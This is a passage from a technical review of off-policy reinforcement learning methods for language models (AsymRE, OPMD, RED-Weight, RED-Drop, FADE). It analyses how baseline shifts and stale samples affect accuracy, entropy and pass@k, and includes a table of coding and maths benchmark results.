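Yao and colleagues created staleness both by delaying updates, as Arnal and colleagues did, and by holding back every batch for a fixed number of steps, so that no sample was fresh. In the second case, the improvement theorem does not guarantee that the current policy won't get worse, because that policy is already ahead of the behaviour policy. Yao and colleagues report that both methods were effective in this case too, but they published the results as curves, without final scores.

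Similar performance would fit the imitation account but would be little evidence against the alternative, because at these settings the two methods are almost the same near the behaviour policy. When x = log(π(y)/μ(y)) is small, the KL divergence of μ from π is about half the average of x². AsymRE's extra term is 0.1 times that divergence, or about 0.05 times the average of x². OPMD's penalty is also 0.05 times the average of x², because its coefficient is 0.1 and its loss contains a factor of one half.

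The AsymRE and OPMD penalties differ clearly only when the policy has moved a long way. A sampled response that has fallen to 1 per cent of its old probability adds 0.46 to AsymRE's penalty and 1.06 to OPMD's. A response that has become more likely lowers AsymRE's penalty but raises OPMD's. Only runs with that much drift could distinguish the explanations, and the paper does not report how far the policy drifted in its runs.

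Two other methods from the same paper are more informative. The first, RED-Weight, multiplies each response's advantage by the exponential of that advantage, which favours successes. On a set of about 54,000 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned higher rewards with RED-Weight than with GRPO at a similar KL distance from the initial model. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned higher rewards at a smaller distance. The Qwen result suggests that restraint alone does not explain the gain, because the model earned more reward without staying closer to its starting point. But distance from the initial model is not distance from the stale data, and the comparison was again with GRPO.

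With rewards of 0 and 1, RED-Weight is also a lowered baseline. If the advantage is reward minus group mean, a success and a failure in the same group differ by exactly 1 in advantage, so the exponential reduces every failure's weight to 1/e, or 37 per cent, relative to a success. This is SPO's rule with α = 0.37, equivalent to a baseline of 0.27 on a prompt the behaviour policy solves half the time and 0.02 on one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Like SPO, RED-Weight never gives a failure positive weight. Its good results suggest that AsymRE's slight imitation of failures on hard prompts is not essential, which counts slightly against the imitation account.

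The other method, RED-Drop, fits neither explanation well. When a group has more failures than successes, it discards failures at random until the numbers match, then recomputes the mean. With two successes and six failures, it keeps two of each and weights them +0.5 and −0.5. Each failure is kept a third of the time, so its average weight is −0.17. The plain group mean would give weights of +0.75 and −0.25, which have the same three-to-one ratio. In expectation, then, RED-Drop only makes smaller updates on hard prompts, without favouring successes or adding imitation. Yao and colleagues still report that it performs about as well as wide clipping on GSM8K, on fresh and stale data. Part of the problem at a shift of zero may therefore come from large updates on prompts where most samples are failures.

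Separating the explanations requires holding the drift constant. A developer could train one model with OPMD's penalty and another with success-weighting that never rewards a failure, tuning both so that each round ends at the same divergence from the behaviour policy. Equal accuracy would favour the imitation explanation. Higher accuracy for the success-weighted model would mean that weighting successes helps beyond keeping the model close to the behaviour policy. A third run with RED-Drop would test whether either the penalty or the success-weighting is needed.

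### Which emphasis keeps answers varied

The evidence on variety appears to conflict. Arnal and colleagues found that entropy fell faster at higher baselines, which suggests that emphasising successes preserves variety. But Zhu and colleagues found that training on successes alone reduced pass@256, while training on failures alone did not.

Decugis and colleagues agreed with Zhu on entropy but not on pass@k. In their programming experiments, favouring successes made entropy collapse, while favouring failures kept it high but eventually reduced pass@100. The table gives some results for their 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the AIME problems test whether the training carries over to mathematics.

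| Weighting | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@100 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 21.3 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 68.3 |
| Labelled as AsymRE | 38.1 | 63.0 | 27.5 | 63.3 |
| Failures weighted double | 35.7 | 60.5 | 26.6 | 66.0 |
| Lone successes only | 33.8 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 70.4 |
| Hard problems emphasised | 40.3 | 66.0 | 26.6 | 64.9 |
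| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 28.6 | 68.3 |

The AsymRE row cannot be read as a test of a lowered baseline, because Decugis and colleagues give the recommended shift as +0.01 instead of the original −0.1. They do not state which value they ran. If they ran +0.01, then on a problem solved in half the attempts, successes were weighted +0.49 and failures −0.51, compared with +0.50 and −0.50 under GRPO's centred rewards. They also list the method's gradient size as 0.97 times GRPO's, which fits a very small shift.

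On that reading, the row is close to a second GRPO run, and the difference between the two runs roughly measures the noise. That difference is 0.7 points at pass@1 on LiveCodeBench but 5 points at pass@100 on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Most of the AIME differences in the table are 5 points or less. The loss of variety that the paper attributes to AsymRE is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of raising the baseline by 0.01, and it doesn't show what happens when the baseline is lowered.

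The scheme with the clearest effect on variety keeps successes and failures in balance. It multiplies GRPO's centred rewards by the share of responses that failed, so hard problems count for more. This raised pass@100 on LiveCodeBench by 3.5 points over GRPO but did not help pass@100 on AIME. FADE, the paper's proposed method, starts with the same emphasis on hard problems and relaxes it as the success rate rises. Once entropy drops below a target, it also weights failures more heavily, by a factor of up to 3.3. It has the best LiveCodeBench scores at both ends of the pass@k range. In code, at least, which problems were emphasised seems to have mattered more than the balance between successes and failures.

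Entropy is also a poor proxy for useful variety, because a policy can spread its probability over many wrong answers. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between a policy's entropy and its pass@100. In the MinPRO experiments, CISPO's entropy rose sharply as its reward collapsed, whereas entropy fell during the collapse that Arnal and colleagues recorded.

Problems with a formula derived by Decugis and colleagues explain part of the conflict over entropy more simply. In the formula, entropy changes in proportion to the average weight on a response. As printed, it implies that favouring successes raises entropy, but their text says that favouring successes lowers it. By Williams's theorem, neither version can hold in expectation on fresh samples, so the entropy changes they observed must come from something else, such as sampling noise, clipping or slight staleness.

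On stale samples, a lowered baseline pulls the model towards an older and usually more varied policy, so entropy falls more slowly, as Arnal and colleagues saw. Decugis and colleagues kept sending the newest model to the machines that generate responses, so this pull could preserve little variety. Zhu and colleagues also used nearly fresh samples. Favouring successes could therefore preserve variety when the data is old but reduce it when the data is new.

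Few pass@k results exist for training on stale data. The MinPRO paper reports them for five methods on three competition benchmarks at n = 2, but not for AsymRE. On the 8B model, GRPO is 14.6 points behind MinPRO with one attempt and 3.3 points behind with 128. Stale training hurt GRPO's reliability far more than the range of problems it could solve. CISPO is behind MinPRO with one attempt and slightly ahead with 128, but on the 14B model MinPRO is ahead at both.

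The missing experiment is to train with the same baseline shifts, from −0.3 to +0.3, on both fresh and stale samples, and to measure pass@k up to 256 at checkpoints with equal pass@1. If the explanation above is right, lower baselines would preserve more variety in the stale runs and less in the fresh ones. If the baselines ranked the same way in both, that would mean the balance of successes and failures matters regardless of which policy generated the samples.
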